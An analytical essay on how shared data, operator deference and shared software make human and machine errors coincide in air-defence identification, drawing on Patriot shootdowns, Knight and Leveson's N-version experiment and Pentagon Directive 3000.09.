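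*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that people defer more to a system once they believe it works well. It also cites research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing each make mistakes. Deference may therefore grow during a long run of correct answers and fall sharply after one obvious error. The Patriot officers whose screen showed 15 missiles at once had already stopped trusting it.

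To measure these quantities for a real weapon, testers would need to know what each track really was and have operators record their own judgement of it before seeing the machine's. Otherwise, when an operator and a machine agreed, testers could not tell whether both had good evidence or one had copied the other.

### When a veto helps

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) lists every combination of right and wrong judgements by a weapon's operator and its computer. The computer recognises people and objects that the laws of war protect, such as a hospital marked with a red cross. It can call off an attack but cannot start one, so an attack goes ahead only if the operator and the computer both judge the target unprotected.

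| Operator's judgement | Machine's judgement | If the target is protected | If the target is not protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | No attack | Lawful attack lost |
| Protected | Not protected | Operator prevents the attack | Operator blocks a lawful attack |
| Not protected | Protected | Machine prevents the attack | Machine blocks a lawful attack |
| Not protected | Not protected | Wrongful attack | Lawful attack |

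The operator's veto prevents an attack on a protected target in only one of the eight outcomes, when the machine has missed the target's protected status and the operator has noticed it. If both rely on the same faulty source, this outcome becomes rarer and wrongful attacks become more common. The table lists the logical possibilities without their rates.

The same reasoning applies in air defence. If either of two checks can veto a shot, and each errs independently 1 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of enemies get through. If the checks share 20 per cent of their errors, that figure falls to 1.8 per cent, but attacks on friends become 20 times as common. If they share all their errors, two checks are no better than one.

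Devitt and her co-authors mainly want the machine to catch people's mistakes. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, the vast majority of which came from human error. Software that finds a red cross in a video could help an operator who has overlooked it. But they also point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to make out a coloured marking. Software using the same infrared image would have the same problem.

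In 1983, a human overrode a false nuclear alarm after a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches with its highest level of confidence. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had "a funny feeling in my gut", put the odds of a real attack at 50–50 and reported a malfunction. His doubt came from outside the alarm system, so it could correct the system's error. But one correct hunch is poor evidence of how often such hunches would be right.

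### Sixty batteries

Correlation between weapons has a different effect from correlation between a weapon and its operator. About 60 Patriot fire units took part in the Iraq war. If each had a 1 per cent chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft on a given night, the expected number of errors that night would be 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, whether or not the errors were correlated, because expected values add.

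The table compares independent errors with a case in which a shared fault affects every battery on one night in 500. In the second case, separate errors make up the rest of each battery's 1 per cent error rate.

| | Independent errors | Some errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors per night | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of no errors | 55% | 62% |
| Chance of five or more | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 470 |
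| Chance that all 60 err | Practically zero | 1 in 500 |

With the shared fault, there are more quiet nights and a few disastrous ones. A clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks. For *n* weapons with error probability *p* and a correlation ρ between any two, the variance of the number of errors is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Here ρ is about 0.2, so the variance is nearly 13 times what it would be with independent errors. Sixty batteries then provide about as much information on the error rate as five independent ones.

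In 2007, eight F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line, according to remarks by a retired Air Force general that Horowitz and colleagues cite. All eight had the same software fault and met its trigger together. Scharre worries about autonomous weapons partly because identical software can repeat a failure in this way before anyone intervenes. He and his co-authors add that automation can leave little slack between actions, so people have less time to stop a chain of errors.

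Eight human navigators would be unlikely to all forget how to find their position at the same line on the map, but people can share faults too. Patriot crews all had similar training, so replacing one crew with another might have made little difference.

Sixty simultaneous errors is an extreme example, because a shared fault usually needs a local trigger. The criteria that led the system to classify the Tornado as a missile mattered only when an aircraft without a working IFF reply descended towards a battery. Shared software can therefore cause the same error in different places on different days, which gives commanders a chance to prevent the next error if they recognise that the first came from a shared fault.

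### Twenty-seven programs for one task

One way to avoid shared software faults is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the majority of the programs decide the output. This method, called N-version programming, promises very high reliability if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. (Leveson later analysed the Black Hawk shootdown.)

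Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program received simulated radar echoes, decided whether they came from a threat and signalled whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

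Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together in only about 127 cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

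About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four student programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, so they probably made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult.

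Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same cases. The mistake with the cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it caused more than one program to fail on the same case only eight times.

The experiment used students, one task and programs of at most 1,004 lines, so its figures may not apply to a large weapon system. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

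Adding a second program could still help a great deal, though far less than it would if programs failed independently. The published counts imply that, on average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million and two programs picked at random failed together in about 13. With independent failures, the figure for two programs would have been less than one per million.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. As with the Mode 5 tests, ruling out a rare failure takes a huge number of trials, and joint failures should be even rarer than individual ones.

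Language models have revived interest in the method by making programs much cheaper to write, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). People have started to generate many versions from one specification. But versions written by the same language model may share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

Feldman and colleagues worry about a similar problem with AI in weapons. Few commercial models perform a given task equally well, and often only one is best for a given set of data. If every weapon uses that model, it becomes a single point of failure. They recommend using several different models for each task and rebuilding them regularly, so that an enemy who obtains one cannot rely on exploiting its weaknesses.

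Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure how often different models make the same mistake. Models with different designs could still fail together if developers trained them on the same images. A buyer would have to test the models on the same difficult targets and count how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did.

### Shared faults in the real cases

Some of the shootdowns involved a documented shared fault, while in others the dependence is an inference from what people did.

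| Case | Shared data | Deference | Shared software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Documented: computer and crew both relied on a silent transponder | Training to trust the system documented; effect on this crew inferred | Broad missile criteria documented; their use in other batteries inferred |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Batteries apparently reported the same false missile; cause disputed | Doubtful, since the tactical director may not have meant to fire | Several batteries reported false missiles; radar interference may explain some |
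| Gettysburg, 2024 | Documented: IFF replies did not always match tracks | Over-reliance criticised, but people decided the jets were missiles | IFF fault reported across the fleet |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Inferred: failed IFF checks primed the visual check | Wingman followed lead pilot, not a machine | None known |

Deference is the hardest to establish because it depends on what an operator was thinking. Horowitz and colleagues treat both Patriot shootdowns as examples of automation bias. That label probably fits the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. But the crew also received no IFF reply, which seemed to support the computer's classification, so even operators who checked it carefully might have fired.

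Nobody knows whether the crew that shot down the Tornado would have fired if the computer had shown the track as unknown. On Gettysburg, the computer did show the jets as unknown, so that shot would not have been prevented if the crew had trusted its classifications less.

On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew got the airliner's altitude wrong but the computer did not, so a check that compared the two could have caught the error.

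### The case for sharing more data

The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry into the 2003 failures both criticised the isolation of Patriot batteries. They wanted the batteries to have more shared data, even though shared data can make people and machines fail together.

There was a good case for sharing data, because it can reduce errors by more than enough to make up for the correlation between them. If an isolated operator and machine each misidentify 5 per cent of friendly aircraft, independently, both are wrong about one aircraft in 400. If a network cuts each error rate to 1 per cent, but a fifth of the remaining errors are shared, both are wrong about roughly one in 485, a slight improvement. If half the remaining errors are shared, however, both are wrong about roughly one in 200, which is worse than in isolation.

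Radar measurements from another unit can help a crew judge a track for itself. If the other unit passes on only the word "missile", the crew has no evidence to check. Several units may then appear to confirm the report when they are all repeating it.

Suppose a crew starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a track is a missile, and a report from one battery multiplies those odds by 20, raising the probability to about 69 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to about 98 per cent. But if the second battery repeated the first battery's report, or the same interference affected both, the probability should stay at about 69 per cent, and a crew that treats the reports as independent will be far too confident.

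Devitt and colleagues describe a system called TIDY for reducing this double counting. It groups sources by features such as organisation, location and expertise, on the assumption that similar sources tend to give similar reports, and uses the groups to choose which sources to consult and how to combine them. Two Patriot batteries with the same radar and software would presumably belong in one group, and a pilot's sighting in another. But the grouping has to reflect what causes the errors, because two sources from different armies may still depend on the same IFF reply.

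### What would make the checks more independent

The most direct remedy for shared data is an independent sensor that still works when the original source fails. Another IFF mode would not help if the transponder has lost power, but a camera or a receiver that recognises an aircraft's radar signals does not need the transponder. These sensors can fail because of darkness, cloud or pilots who switch their radar off, but these weaknesses differ from the transponder's. Ideally, the person who interprets the picture should not know the result of the IFF check, since the Black Hawks' failed checks probably influenced what the F-15 pilots thought they saw.

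Protected return routes also work without a transponder, but a route can be a common cause of failure. One missing order could leave a whole group of pilots flying the old route, or a whole group of batteries without the new one.

Fault alerts cost less than new sensors, and they would have helped in both the Tornado and Gettysburg cases. They do not make the person and machine independent, but they let both give little weight to a missing reply. The alert has to reach the people who might fire. A cockpit warning protects a pilot only if it leads to a radio call, a safer route or some other action. Intermittent faults are harder to catch, because a system may pass its test and fail a minute later. Crews also need to know what to do after an alert, such as disregarding missing replies until the equipment works again.

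Having several teams write the software independently could prevent some of the repeated errors that come from programming mistakes. But the Tornado looked like a missile under the criteria the software was given, and every program that followed those criteria correctly would have made the same error. For independent work to help, people would have had to decide separately, before any programming, how to tell a missile from an aircraft.

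Designers must also decide what a weapon should do when its programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that responded by turning the signals red, and an Airbus flap control that disconnected itself because the aircraft could fly safely without it. A railway can usually stop its trains, but a ship facing a missile has no equally safe choice, because holding fire may kill the crew. Disagreement is still useful when there is time to consult a person, especially one who has other information.

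Using different software can also create new failures where systems connect, as happened in the 2013 test of Mode 5. Having the services use different classifiers but share one well-tested connection would probably be safer than also letting each choose its own connection.

A delay before firing helps only if it brings new evidence. Even a short delay might have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change, but waiting for a dead transponder to reply adds almost nothing. A fixed delay for every target would be dangerous, since a sea-skimming missile could arrive before the delay ends. Commanders could require a delay only when the estimated time to impact allows it, but this works badly if the computer has misclassified an aircraft as a missile and calculated the time on that basis.

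### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on automated weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and test them again after changes to make sure the changes have not weakened critical safety features. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or seek further input from an operator.

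The requirements relevant to these failures include displays that show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. Patriot's crews lacked such a display in 2003 if the tactical director did not realise that readying a launcher would fire it. The system must also give "transparent feedback on system status", which could include an alert that IFF has failed. Training must cover the system's limitations as well as its capabilities.

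The directive does not require operators to have identification data independent of the machine's, or different weapons to use different software. Under its definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank potential targets and decide when to fire, as long as an operator selects the target. A weapon therefore still meets the definition if its crew approves a target based on the machine's faulty identification.

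Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against urgent or overwhelming attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. Phalanx and Patriot appear to fit this second exemption, but they must still meet the rules on testing, training and displays.

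However, before a weapon enters service, the senior reviewers must confirm that someone will monitor its data inputs for changes that could contribute to failures. One such change would be a drop in the share of friendly aircraft that answer IFF challenges. Exempt weapons have a more general monitoring requirement, which covers changes in their design or surroundings but does not mention data inputs.

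Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new directive kept the old one's ambiguity about human judgement, and the Arms Control Association noted that the new directive does not explain what levels of judgement are "appropriate". A clearer standard for identification could specify what other evidence operators must have and how much time they must have to use it.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons may already be changing. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update that policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need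 an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, whereas people start the action now. A Pentagon official said that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But a person who only monitors has to notice an error and stop it in time, and both are hard if the screen shows only the data that misled the AI.
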